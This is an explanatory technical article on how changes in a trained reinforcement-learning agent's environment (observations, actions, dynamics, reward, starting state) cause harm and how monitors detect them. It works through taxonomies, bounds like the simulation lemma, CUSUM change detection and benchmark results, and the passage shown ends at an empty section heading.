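# Which Changes in Its Environment Endanger a Trained Agent

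## What can change around a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment responds, and a number called the reward scores the outcome. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Such agents play games, walk, drive and manage power grids. Much of the learning happens in simulators or under controlled conditions. The trained agent then operates elsewhere, where a sensor may be noisier, the floor smoother or a motor more worn than in training.

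A change in a trained agent's environment is dangerous if it makes the agent perform much worse, and more so if nobody notices. The most harmful changes are not always the easiest to notice, and comparing changes by harm or visibility requires saying exactly what has changed. The usual terms are little help with this. "Distributional shift" generally means a mismatch between the data an agent learned from and the data it later meets, "out-of-distribution" describes conditions that training did not cover, and "non-stationarity" describes conditions that change while the agent is at work. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that none of these terms identifies which part of the interaction changed. A method may therefore be called robust to distributional shift after being tested on only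 one or two disturbances.

### The loop between agent and world

When a four-legged robot walks across a warehouse, the robot and its surroundings are at each instant in some state, s, which includes the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the trunk, the load on its back, the grip of the floor and the boxes ahead. The robot receives only an observation, o, made up of readings from joint sensors, a gyroscope and a camera. These readings cover part of the state and contain errors. The policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action, a, which here is a set of motor commands. The dynamics are the physical rules that determine the next state, s′, from the current state and the action. A reward, r, scores the step, for example by the distance gained minus a penalty for energy use, and the cycle repeats.

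The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, from a reset to the end of the run. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. This whole setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent observes only part of the state, the process is partially observable.

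The agent acts in a closed loop, where each action affects what it observes next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, say this is why an agent's inputs cannot be treated as independent samples. If the robot misreads its tilt, it takes a wrong step and ends up in a posture it seldom met in training. The next command starts from that posture, and the following steps may correct the error or enlarge it.

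During training, an algorithm keeps adjusting the network's parameters. A frozen policy is one whose parameters no longer change once the agent is in use, so a fall today does not make a fall tomorrow less likely. The policy still reacts to every new observation, and if it has a memory of recent events, it can change its behaviour as evidence accumulates. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt this way, using the history in their input while all parameters stay fixed.

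### Five places where a change can enter

Wibowo and colleagues derive their classification from the joint probability of everything that happens in one step, p(s, o, a, s′, r). The chain rule of probability splits any such expression into a product in which each variable depends on those before it:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, o, a) · p(r | s, o, a, s′)

The vertical bar means "given". Two factors then become simpler. Once the true state and the action are known, the observation adds nothing to a prediction of the next state, since the floor does not respond to what the gyroscope reads. The observation therefore drops out of the fourth factor. It drops out of the fifth for the same reason, which leaves:

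p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The first factor counts as a separate source only at a reset, where it gives the distribution of the starting state, s₀. Every later state comes out of the dynamics of the step before. Each factor is a channel through which a change can enter:

- **Starting state**, p(s₀). The robot begins its run on a ramp, having always begun on level ground in training.
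- **Observation**, p(o | s). Dust settles on the camera lens, and the same scene gives a different image.
- **Action**, p(a | s, o). The trained network moves to a cheaper chip that rounds numbers more coarsely, so that the same readings sometimes produce a different command. Wibowo and colleagues call this channel "policy implementation".
- **Dynamics**, p(s′ | s, a). The floor is wet. From the same posture and with the same command, the feet end up somewhere else.
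- **Reward**, p(r | s, a, s′). The price of electricity triples, and the same stride is worth less.

On this account, a shift is a difference between the joint distributions before and after, for given policy parameters, and it requires a change in at least one of the five mechanisms. Variation in the data is not enough. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The agent sees something new each time, but no shift has occurred. If the obstacles begin to move at random or two cells at a time, the dynamics have changed. Unusual states in mid-run are not evidence that the starting state has changed, because a heavy load can produce them through the dynamics alone. A change must also affect situations that occur. Ice in an aisle that the robot never enters leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

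### Cases that depend on bookkeeping

Wibowo and colleagues count action noise as a change in dynamics, though a newcomer might call it an action fault. Suppose a worn motor adds random jitter to every movement. The symbol a stands for the command before any jitter, and the policy still issues the same command for the same readings. The jitter changes the state that follows from the command, so it belongs to the dynamics. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, apply the same rule to attacks that tamper with an action after the policy has chosen it.

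The rule suits the data that monitoring programs usually have. In Mittag and colleagues' setting, the log records the command, but after an actuator fault the machine may execute something else. If a were defined as the executed movement instead, the same jitter would belong to the third factor and the physics would count as unchanged. Either convention works, but readers need to know which one is in use to interpret a comparison of "action" and "dynamics" changes. Engineers ordinarily use "action fault" for both a chip that computes the command wrongly and a motor that fails to carry it out.

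An action that stops working is also a change in dynamics if the robot can still send the command but nothing moves. Schott and colleagues use a separate category for changes to the set of available actions, where an action is removed or a new one is added.

The policy network receives unfamiliar pixels whether the scenery or the camera changes, but these changes fall into different categories. The state includes the whole scene, down to the paint on the walls. Repainting a wall before the run therefore changes the starting state, since the scene at reset is different but the camera turns scenes into images exactly as before. A moving background or a swinging lamp changes the dynamics because it alters how the scene develops from one step to the next. Only a change to the camera itself, such as its position, angle or field of view, is a change in observation.

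This convention affects which studies a reader will find under each category. Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven published studies as an illustration and assigned none to the observation channel, even though several changed what the agent saw. Some changes also fit more than one category. A different robot arm moves differently under the same command and looks different to the camera, so it changes both the dynamics and the starting state.

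### Other ways to sort the same events

In an earlier paper, *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues considered the hazards a driverless warehouse vehicle might meet, such as a new layout, an unusual starting position or noisy sensors, and traced each to one or two elements of the decision process.

Work on detection often uses a coarser division. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines a sensory anomaly as one that changes what the agent observes but not the transition function, and a semantic anomaly as one that changes the transition function. Noise on a gyroscope is sensory, and altered gravity is semantic. A hailstorm causes both, since the ice degrades a self-driving car's camera image and makes the road slippery. These two categories don't cover changes to the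 starting state or the reward.

Robust-Gymnasium (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than sixty simulated tasks for testing robustness, takes a third approach. It uses three kinds of "disruptors", which act at four points in the loop. The first distorts the state before the policy receives it, and can also distort the reward the policy receives. The second alters the action before it is executed. The third changes the environment itself, meaning its dynamics and reward rule. Changes to the environment can come from inside the robot, such as a torso that grows from 0.3 to 0.5 units in length, or from outside, such as wind.

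Applied to the walking robot, the definitions give different answers for the same event:

| Event | Wibowo and colleagues | Nasvytis and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on a ramp | starting state | no category | environment |
| Dust on the lens | observation | sensory | observation |
| Network on a coarser chip | action | no category | action |
| Jitter in a motor | dynamics | semantic | action |
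| Wet floor | dynamics | semantic | environment |
| New reward rule | reward | no category | environment |
| Noise in the reported reward | reward | no category | observation |

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer library by some of the same researchers, adds latency and "semantic" shifts to the list. Latency is a delay in observation or action. Semantic shifts are changes in appearance or in the relations between visual cues, objects and goals, so the term covers a recoloured box but not altered gravity, the reverse of its usage in detection. Treating latency as a separate class makes sense because a late observation depends on an earlier state, and the factor p(o | s) can describe it only if we extend the state to include the recent past.

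### How a change unfolds, and who meets it

Two changes in the same channel can develop at very different speeds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) precisely defines changes for testing detectors, the programs that raise an alarm when data look abnormal. Each change has a severity σ from 0 to 1. In the sudden version of a dynamics change, the simulator multiplies every step's movement by 1 + 1.5σ from a set moment onwards, as though the robot had taken on a load or reached different ground. In the gradual version, the multiplier rises to the same value over 200 steps, as though a joint were slowly losing its lubricant. At full severity, the sudden change immediately makes each movement two and a half times as large, whereas the gradual change has made movements only 7.5 per cent larger after ten steps.

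Other faults are intermittent. In the same benchmark, a failing sensor sets each reading to zero with probability 0.8σ at every step and otherwise reports correctly, whereas a fully stuck actuator repeats one action until the episode resets. Another variant distorts the dynamics only when the policy issues one particular command. For changes over longer periods, Run and Ding distinguish recurring conditions from degradation that proceeds in only one direction.

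Errors can also depend on one another. Nasvytis and colleagues note that most early test scenarios used noise that was independent at each step, whereas a smudge on a lens pushes many readings in a row the same way. They model such dependent errors as Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where the error Y at each step is a fraction φ of the previous error plus a new random part ε. The errors are independent when φ = 0, but when φ = 0.95, half of any error remains after about 14 steps. The typical size of the noise can be the same in both cases, so a single reading isn't enough to tell them apart.

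Most of these changes are accidental, but an adversary chooses the disturbance to cause damage, usually within some limit on its size.

It also matters whether the agent is still learning. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes that occur between training and deployment from those that occur during ongoing interaction, and the two can combine. The main question for a frozen policy is how much of its performance survives, while for an agent that keeps learning, the speed of recovery matters too. Such an agent's data also drift just because its parameters change, but the taxonomy does not count this as a shift.

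An observation error affects the world only if it alters what the policy does, as Schott and colleagues point out, while a change in dynamics acts on the state directly. Some tests leave out the effect of observation errors on the policy. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues add sensor noise, dropout and delay to the record of a finished, healthy run. The detector receives the false readings, but the robot never acted on them, so the data include no stumbles caused by them. They apply actuator and dynamics faults while the robot is running, so the data include the consequences of those faults.

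### Why altered data do not identify the cause

Suppose the robot's log shows a command for a 30-centimetre stride but a measured advance of only 20 centimetres. A wet floor, a weak motor or a position sensor that reads low would each explain the difference. The sensor belongs to a different channel from the other two.

Changes in two channels can hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. The camera reports "left" 70 per cent of the time in both periods. The joint distribution of states and observations has changed completely, since "left" now always means right, but the observations alone don't reveal this. The change can become detectable once the agent moves, because the image moves the wrong way.

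In a controlled experiment, the experimenter introduces the change and so knows the cause. Wibowo and colleagues treat identifying the changed channel from data as an open problem outside the laboratory. For one version of this problem in control engineering, *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that if the trace of one actuator or sensor fault in the measured outputs overlaps with the traces of the others at a given state, no linear filter of those outputs can isolate that fault at that state. Because the limit depends on the state, two faults that look identical while a robot stands still may become distinguishable once it walks.

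## How are harm and visibility measured, and can a harmful change stay hidden?

Even if nobody can tell which channel has changed, it may be possible to tell that something has changed and how much harm it does. Harm is the policy's value in the original environment minus its value in the changed one, where value is the expected return from a given starting state. The policy is the same in both environments, which suits an agent that no longer learns.

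Wibowo and colleagues divide the drop in score by the original score, which makes losses easier to compare across tasks. They also report the raw scores, because a poor agent can have a small relative loss. In a driving simulator's hardest weather, an agent trained with DrQ loses 40 per cent of its score and one trained with SRM loses 51 per cent, but the SRM agent still scores 45 points to the DrQ agent's 23.

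Regret instead measures how much worse the agent does than the best possible agent in the changed world. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, apply it to CartPole, a simulated cart that must move left or right to keep a pole upright. If a sideways force on the cart is stronger than the agent's pushes, the pole falls whatever the agent does. The harm is severe, but the regret is zero because no other agent would do better. Regret is therefore a better guide than harm to whether retraining could help, though harm better indicates what the owner stands to lose.

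Visibility depends on the log, the record of observations, actions and rewards that a monitoring program can read. Let f₀ be the probability distribution of the logged data under normal conditions and f₁ the distribution after a change. For a single item of data x, the evidence that the change has happened is ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if x is more likely after the change and negative if it is less likely. The average of this evidence over data from the changed world is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

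D(f₁‖f₀) = E₁[ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))]

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the average moves to 0.1, each reading supplies 0.005 units of evidence on average, and if it moves to 1, each supplies 0.5. If the change produces readings that were impossible before, the divergence is infinite, because one such reading proves that something changed. The divergence also depends on what the log records, so a change that is obvious in a log with camera images may not appear in one that holds only joint angles.

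### Four combinations

A visible change does not always harm performance. In CartPole, Boult and colleagues measured how far the next observed state differed from the one the agent's internal model predicted. The difference grew when they altered the strength of the agent's pushes or added a sideways force. Their controller simulates each possible action one step ahead and picks the better one. With the wrong push strength or gravity in its model, it balanced the pole as well as before, except at extremes where the push was too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to knock the pole over at once. But with the wrong sideways force in the model, performance worsened as the error grew.

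The harm depends on whether the change leads the agent to choose the wrong action. Under a sideways force to the right, the agent should push the cart left more often, so an agent unaware of the force chooses wrongly. Under a moderate change in gravity, the controller's choices remain good enough. Boult and colleagues therefore sort novelties by the regret of an agent that was optimal before the change. If that regret is zero, the agent can ignore the novelty. The gravity result comes from a simple task and a controller that plans with a physics model, so it doesn't show that changes in gravity are harmless for neural-network policies in general.

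Some novelties are also invisible. If the simulated world contained a second cart that the agent could not observe and that never affected the first, no change to the second cart would alter the agent's observations. Boult and colleagues call such a change an imperceptible novelty.

*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) measured harm and detection in the same experiment. A controller balances a pole on a cart that moves on a plane among flying balls, and its score is the fraction of 200 time steps for which the pole stays up. One team introduced changes without telling the team that had built the controller and the detector. When the balls changed in properties such as number or size, the detector always raised an alarm, but the controller's score stayed within its normal range in 93 per cent of trials. When the balls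 behaved differently, for example by aiming at the cart, the detector again always raised an alarm, and the average score was only 0.47. When the balls interacted with one another differently, the detector raised an alarm in 1 per cent of trials, and the score was 0.90.

| | Visible in the log | Hidden from the log |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | CartPole with a different push strength | A second cart that never affects the first |
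| **Much harm** | Balls that aim at the cart | A mirrored camera and swapped starting sides, with no reward recorded |

A change falls in the last cell only under special conditions. To find them, we need to know how much harm a change can do and how much evidence that harm must leave.

### How a small change adds up

The simulation lemma bounds the harm that a change of a given size can do. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002 for agents that learn a model of their world. If the model's rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to the true ones, any policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in the real world. The same mathematics applies when the training environment is treated as the model and the changed environment as the real world.

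Let R be the expected reward in each state under the policy, and let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to every other. A hat marks the changed world. The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V = R + γPV

V̂ = R̂ + γP̂V̂

Subtracting the second line from the first and regrouping gives

V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

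The last term is the same gap one step later. Expanding it repeatedly turns the whole gap into a discounted sum of one-step losses along the agent's path in the changed world. Each one-step loss is the reward the agent fails to receive now, R − R̂, plus the future value it loses by landing in worse states, γ(P − P̂)V.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if no state's reward changes by more than ε, the reward part costs at most ε/(1 − γ). For the dynamics part, let q be the largest share of probability that the change moves from some next states to others. The best state is worth at most 1/(1 − γ) and the worst at least 0, so one step can lose γq/(1 − γ). Summing over all steps brings in the factor 1/(1 − γ) a second time:

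harm ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γq/(1 − γ)²

The difference between the two terms is large for an agent that looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Cutting every reward by 1 per cent lowers it to 99. Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same, but at each step the agent has a 1 per cent chance of falling into a state where it earns nothing and from which it never escapes. Each future reward is then multiplied by 0.99 per step for the discount and by another 0.99 per step for the chance of avoiding the trap, so the value falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. This loss is much larger because falling into the trap removes all later rewards, while the cut removes only a hundredth of each.

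For this trap, the formula allows a loss of 99, about twice the true figure. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to double counting. The older derivation lets the change misplace another 1 per cent of the full probability at every step, as though an agent already in the trap could fall into it again. Lobel and Parr instead follow the probability that has not yet strayed from its original course, which is at least (1 − q)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is

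harm ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − q))

No smaller bound can hold in general, because the trap attains this one exactly.

| Chance of the trap per step | Value left | True loss | Loss allowed by the older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 2% | 33.6 | 66.4 | 198 |

The older bound is nearly right for very small changes, and Lobel and Parr show that it is the best straight-line approximation near zero. At 2 per cent, however, it allows a loss of 198 when the agent had only 100 to lose. The squared factor therefore describes the loss only for changes that are small compared with 1 − γ. For larger changes, the loss levels off because the agent has little left to lose.

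These are worst cases. In the university lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson proves an exact identity for changes in dynamics, where the harm depends on (P − P̂)V. If the change moves probability only between states of equal value, this product and the harm are both zero, however large the change. For example, a slippery patch that sends a robot a few centimetres to the left does no harm if the robot can continue just as well from there.

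The algebra also covers some changes outside the dynamics channel, because P and R describe the world and the policy acting together. If a sensor error makes a policy without memory choose a different action, both P and R can change even if the physics stays the same. A new starting state changes neither, and its harm is the difference in V between the old and new starting points.

Lobel and Parr also bound the regret of a policy that is optimal in a simulator but runs in a different, real environment. Its shortfall against the best policy for the real environment is at most twice the bound for a single policy.

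### How quickly evidence accumulates

A single log entry rarely reveals a small change. Detection therefore relies on adding up evidence over time, and the standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". The survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describes how it works. The detector keeps a running total W, which starts at zero. With each new item of data xₙ, it adds the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero if it would become negative:

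Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)))

The detector raises an alarm when the total W reaches a threshold b. Under normal conditions the evidence is negative on average, so W keeps falling back to zero. After the change, W rises by an average of D(f₁‖f₀) per step. Resetting W to zero whenever it would go negative prevents a long normal period from producing a large negative total, which would delay the alarm after a change.

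Xie and colleagues demonstrate this on the sensor whose average moves from 0 to 0.1. The shift is invisible in their plot of the raw readings. The change came at reading 500, and CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 readings later. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted sooner but also raised a false alarm at reading 112.

The threshold thus trades speed against false alarms. Normal data produce evidence of size b by chance with a probability of roughly e⁻ᵇ or less, so a threshold of ln A keeps false alarms at least about A steps apart on average. After a change, the total needs about ln A divided by D steps to reach that threshold:

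detection delay ≈ ln(steps between false alarms) / KL divergence per step

For one false alarm per 10,000 readings, ln A is 9.21. The rule then gives a delay of about 1,840 readings for the shift of 0.1 and about 18 for a shift of 1, so a shift ten times smaller takes a hundred times longer to find. The false alarm rate affects the delay much less because the delay depends on the rate's logarithm. Allowing only one false alarm per million readings lengthens the delay by half.

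No other detector can do substantially better than CUSUM when false alarms are rare. Gary Lorden's 1971 proof of this was the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of his work in statistics. Xie and colleagues report that later work proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false-alarm rate, provided that the data are independent and both distributions are known.

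### Why a large loss leaves evidence

Harm and visibility are linked if the return can be computed from the log. Suppose an episode's return always lies between 0 and 100, and a change lowers the average return by 20. The distribution of logs must then have changed by at least some minimum amount, because the same distribution would give the same average return.

Total variation distance makes this precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the distance between the logs before and after the change is TV, the average return cannot differ by more than 100 × TV. A drop of 20 therefore requires a TV of at least 0.2. Pinsker's inequality, one of several that *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists, connects this distance to the KL divergence:

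TV ≤ √(D/2), and therefore D ≥ 2 × TV²

With TV = 0.2, the KL divergence is at least 0.08 per episode. If we treat each episode as one observation and allow one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, the delay is at most about 9.21/0.08, or 115 episodes.

| Average loss, as a share of the range of returns | Least KL divergence per episode | Longest delay for an ideal detector, in episodes |
|---|---|---|
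| 5% | 0.005 | about 1,840 |
| 10% | 0.02 | about 460 |
| 20% | 0.08 | about 115 |
| 50% | 0.5 | about 18 |

Halving the loss quadruples the longest possible detection delay. When the loss is nearly total, Pinsker's inequality underestimates the evidence, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e⁻ᴰ), gives a tighter bound. A loss of 95 per cent of the range implies a divergence of at least 2.3, and an ideal detector then needs about four episodes.

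Most changes leave far more evidence than this minimum because they alter much in the log besides the return. The experiment with attacking balls shows the same tendency, with faster detection at the levels where scores were lower. Boult and colleagues recorded average scores of 0.63, 0.44 and 0.32 at the three levels of difficulty, and average detection delays of 15.3, 6.4 and 4.0 episodes. The link is partly by design, since their detector treats repeated failures as evidence of a change.

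A large loss implies visible evidence, but a change can be visible without causing any loss. If someone repaints a warehouse wall in a colour that never occurred in training, the change appears in the camera log at once but causes no loss for a robot that navigates by touch.

The argument also concerns average returns, so it offers little protection against rare disasters. If a change creates a 1 in 1,000 chance per episode of losing the entire return, the average loss is 0.1 per cent of the range, the guaranteed divergence is 0.000002, and the guaranteed delay is 4.6 million episodes. In practice, the first disaster may look unusual enough to trigger an alarm by itself, but the alarm would come after the loss.

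### What the ideal detector takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is that the detector's designer knows what change to look for. The formula for CUSUM contains f₁, the distribution of data after the change, which someone has to supply before the change occurs. Engineers might obtain it from a simulator for a known fault such as a stuck joint, but not for an unforeseen one. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) lists the usual substitutes, all of which still require some idea of which changes are possible. A generalized likelihood ratio test fits the most plausible change to the data as they arrive, a mixture test averages over many possible changes, and a robust version is designed for the change that is hardest to distinguish from normal operation.

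Nasvytis and colleagues avoid specifying the fault by running a CUSUM on anomaly scores, which measure how much recent data differ from the training data. The detector can then use only the evidence that the score preserves. If sensor noise changes from independent errors to correlated ones with φ = 0.95 and the same typical size, a score that rates each reading separately contains no evidence of the fault, however long the detector runs. If the noise follows a bell curve and the log records it alone, comparing successive readings yields about 1.16 units of evidence per step. An ideal detector with one false alarm per 10,000 steps would then need about eight steps to detect the change. Experiments are needed to determine how far real detectors fall short of this.

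Basic CUSUM also assumes that successive data points are independent, but the steps within an episode are not. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained agent in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and found that the rewards remained correlated over hundreds of steps. A chance run of low rewards can therefore look like mounting evidence of a fault. Using whole episodes as the data points, as in the calculation above, largely removes this problem if each episode starts afresh. However, the detector must then wait for an episode to end, and Greenberg and Mannor point out that it should catch critical failures in less than one episode.

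Greenberg and Mannor's test works within an episode. From a reference set of normal episodes, it estimates the average reward at each time step and the correlations between steps, then uses the correlations to weight new rewards so that naturally erratic or redundant stretches count for less. In HalfCheetah, 300 reference episodes were enough for reasonable results. If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the change lowers every step's reward by the same amount, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects the change more often. The second condition does not always hold. In their experiments with altered gravity and mass, some changes lowered the reward fairly evenly, while others lowered it mainly during certain parts of the episode.

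The limit of 115 episodes assumes that the change persists. A fault that lasts only ten episodes may end before the evidence reaches the threshold. The delay rule is also an approximation that becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare.

### How lasting harm can stay hidden

If the KL divergence between the log's distributions before and after a change is zero, anything computed from the log keeps the same distribution, including the recorded return. Collecting more data will not reveal the change. Lasting harm can therefore stay completely hidden only if the log omits the harmed quantity or records it wrongly.

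The mirrored camera described by Wibowo and colleagues shows how a harmful change can stay hidden. The camera's image and the agent's usual starting side flip together, so the camera still shows "left" 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent makes one decision per episode. It presses the button on the side the camera shows, and receives a reward of 1 if that is the side the agent is actually on. Before the change it always succeeds, and afterwards it always fails. The divergence between the logs of observations and actions is still zero, because both before and after the change they show "left" and a press of the left button in 70 per cent of episodes.

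Adding the reward to the log reveals the change in the first episode, because a reward of 0 never occurred before. Letting the agent move can also reveal the change, by putting evidence of it into the observations.

Wibowo and colleagues argue that two such changes never cancel in the full joint distribution of states, observations, actions and rewards. Altering the camera changes how each state looks, but it cannot restore how often the agent is actually on the left. The changes cancel only for an observer without access to the true state, and a monitoring program usually lacks that access. A simulator can compute the reward from the true state, but a deployed robot may have no instrument that does so.

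A false record can hide harm even when the log includes a reward. Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends on the distance it travels, which it estimates by counting wheel turns. On a slippery floor, the wheels turn as often as before but the robot covers less ground. The logged reward stays the same, although a gyroscope or camera may still register the slipping. To hide the harm completely, the fault would also have to leave every other recorded signal unchanged. That is unlikely to happen by accident, though an adversary could more realistically aim for it.

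In their 2020 framework, Boult and colleagues call a case "nuisance novelty" when regret computed from the true world disagrees strongly with regret computed from the observations. They advise evaluators to avoid such cases or at least account for them in scoring. An independent measurement can make some of these changes detectable. If a person occasionally notes when the delivery robot's parcels arrive, those records supply the quantity that its wheel counter gets wrong.

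## Which change does most harm when several are tested side by side?

To compare the harm of different changes, an experimenter can train a policy, freeze it and then disturb one channel at a time. Gu and colleagues did this with HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. They trained it without noise, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm. They then added random errors, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, either to the readings the policy received or to the commands it issued. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate the returns:

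| Standard deviation of the noise | Return with noisy observations | Return with noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 (84% lost) | 3,790 (34% lost) |
| 0.15 | 616 (89% lost) | 3,072 (47% lost) |

Even the weaker observation noise did far more damage than the stronger action noise. Raising the noise from 0.10 to 0.15 added 5 percentage points to the loss from noisy observations and 12 points to the loss from noisy actions. The increase was smaller for observations because the runner had already lost 84 per cent of its return and had little left to lose. Comparing these increases alone would therefore make action noise look like the greater threat.

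### The same order in other tasks

Observation noise also did more harm than action noise in several other experiments. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents in simulated control tasks withstood disturbances to their actions better than disturbances to their observations or to the dynamics. Algorithms designed for robustness did about as well as ordinary ones. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports more harm from observation noise than from action noise, in 2022 experiments with a pole on a cart. In those experiments, agents trained with observation noise scored lower at every test level than agents trained without it.

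*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison. Its method, MTC, rewards an agent for regular, predictable movement as well as for the task. The researchers compared MTC with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm it builds on, and with RPC, which limits how much information the policy takes from its observations. After training, they tested the policies with noisy readings, noisy commands and altered body masses.

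The tests included eight robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or locking a door. Averaged over the eight, the success rates were:

| Change | SAC | RPC | MTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise of 0.05 | 27% | 28% | 34% |
| Action noise of 2.0 | 30% | 33% | 44% |
| Body mass × 1.75 | 43% | 44% | 57% |

These are scores under disturbance. Each policy's undisturbed score is the same in every row, so a lower score in its column means more harm. Observation noise does the most harm and extra mass the least, and the full order is the same for all three algorithms.

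Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The MTC policy succeeded at pulling a handle sideways at least 95 per cent of the time under each of the three changes. It succeeded at sliding a plate back 98 per cent of the time with the heavier body, 71 per cent with noisy commands and only 29 per cent with noisy readings.

The action noise in this table is also numerically forty times larger than the observation noise, but that ratio may overstate the case against observation noise, because commands have limits. In their locomotion tests, You and colleagues restricted every noisy command to the range from −1 to 1, because the simulator accepts nothing outside it. With such a limit, noise of 2.0 pushes a command that was near zero to one end of the range about 62 per cent of the time, and more noise cannot push it further. Noise can shift a sensor reading by any amount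 unless the sensor imposes a limit.

The ranking also depends on how large each tested change is. The harm from noise normally shrinks towards zero as the noise does, so observation noise would rank last instead of first if it were small enough. You et al. add that equal increases in noise need not do equal damage. An increase may do moderate damage to an undisturbed policy, more to one that still works under some noise, and almost none to one that has already failed.

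### When the agent keeps learning

Wibowo and colleagues changed all five channels in a single environment, but with agents that continued to learn. Their agents move around a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target, and see only the cells near them. After 250 episodes, one of the following changes takes effect and stays for the remaining 150:

- **Starting state:** the agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
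- **Observation:** the agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions, and whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge.
- **Action:** the program rounds the numbers by which the network chooses among actions.
- **Dynamics:** the obstacles, which used to stand still, move one cell per step.
- **Reward:** the penalty for each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target both shrink from 10 to 1.

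The experiment used three learning algorithms: PPO, A2C and DQN. The table gives the average success rate over the last 50 episodes before the change and over the 150 episodes after it.

| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| New starting side | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Shifted view | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Rounded action values | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| Moving obstacles | 80% | 59% | 46% |
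| New reward values | 75% | 63% | 68% |

DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles and ended the experiment with a success rate of 91 per cent. The same change hurt PPO most, and PPO ended at 40 per cent. With the shifted view, DQN's success rate fell as low as 17 per cent and had recovered only to 61 per cent by the end, while PPO finished at 90 per cent. The worst change therefore depends on which algorithm is tested, and is the shifted view for DQN but the moving obstacles for PPO.

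DQN learns from a store of past experience, whereas A2C and PPO learn only from recent episodes. This may contribute to the reversal, but the algorithms differ in too many other ways for the experiment to show whether it does.

Some of PPO's scores rose after a change because it was still improving when the change came. But under all five changes, each algorithm did worse over the whole run than it did when nothing changed. The ranking of the changes also depends on when the scores are compared. For DQN, rounding did the least harm on average over the 150 episodes, but by the last episode the agent with moving obstacles was doing better than the one with rounding.

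These results are weak evidence about frozen policies, because they combine the initial damage with the speed of relearning. Wibowo and colleagues calculate an "immediate impact" from the first episode after the change, but their success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can shift it by at most 2 percentage points. The new reward values affect success only through further learning, so they would not have changed a frozen agent's success rate. Each condition also had only five runs, and several of the gaps between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs.

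### Delays, failed sensors and changing bodies

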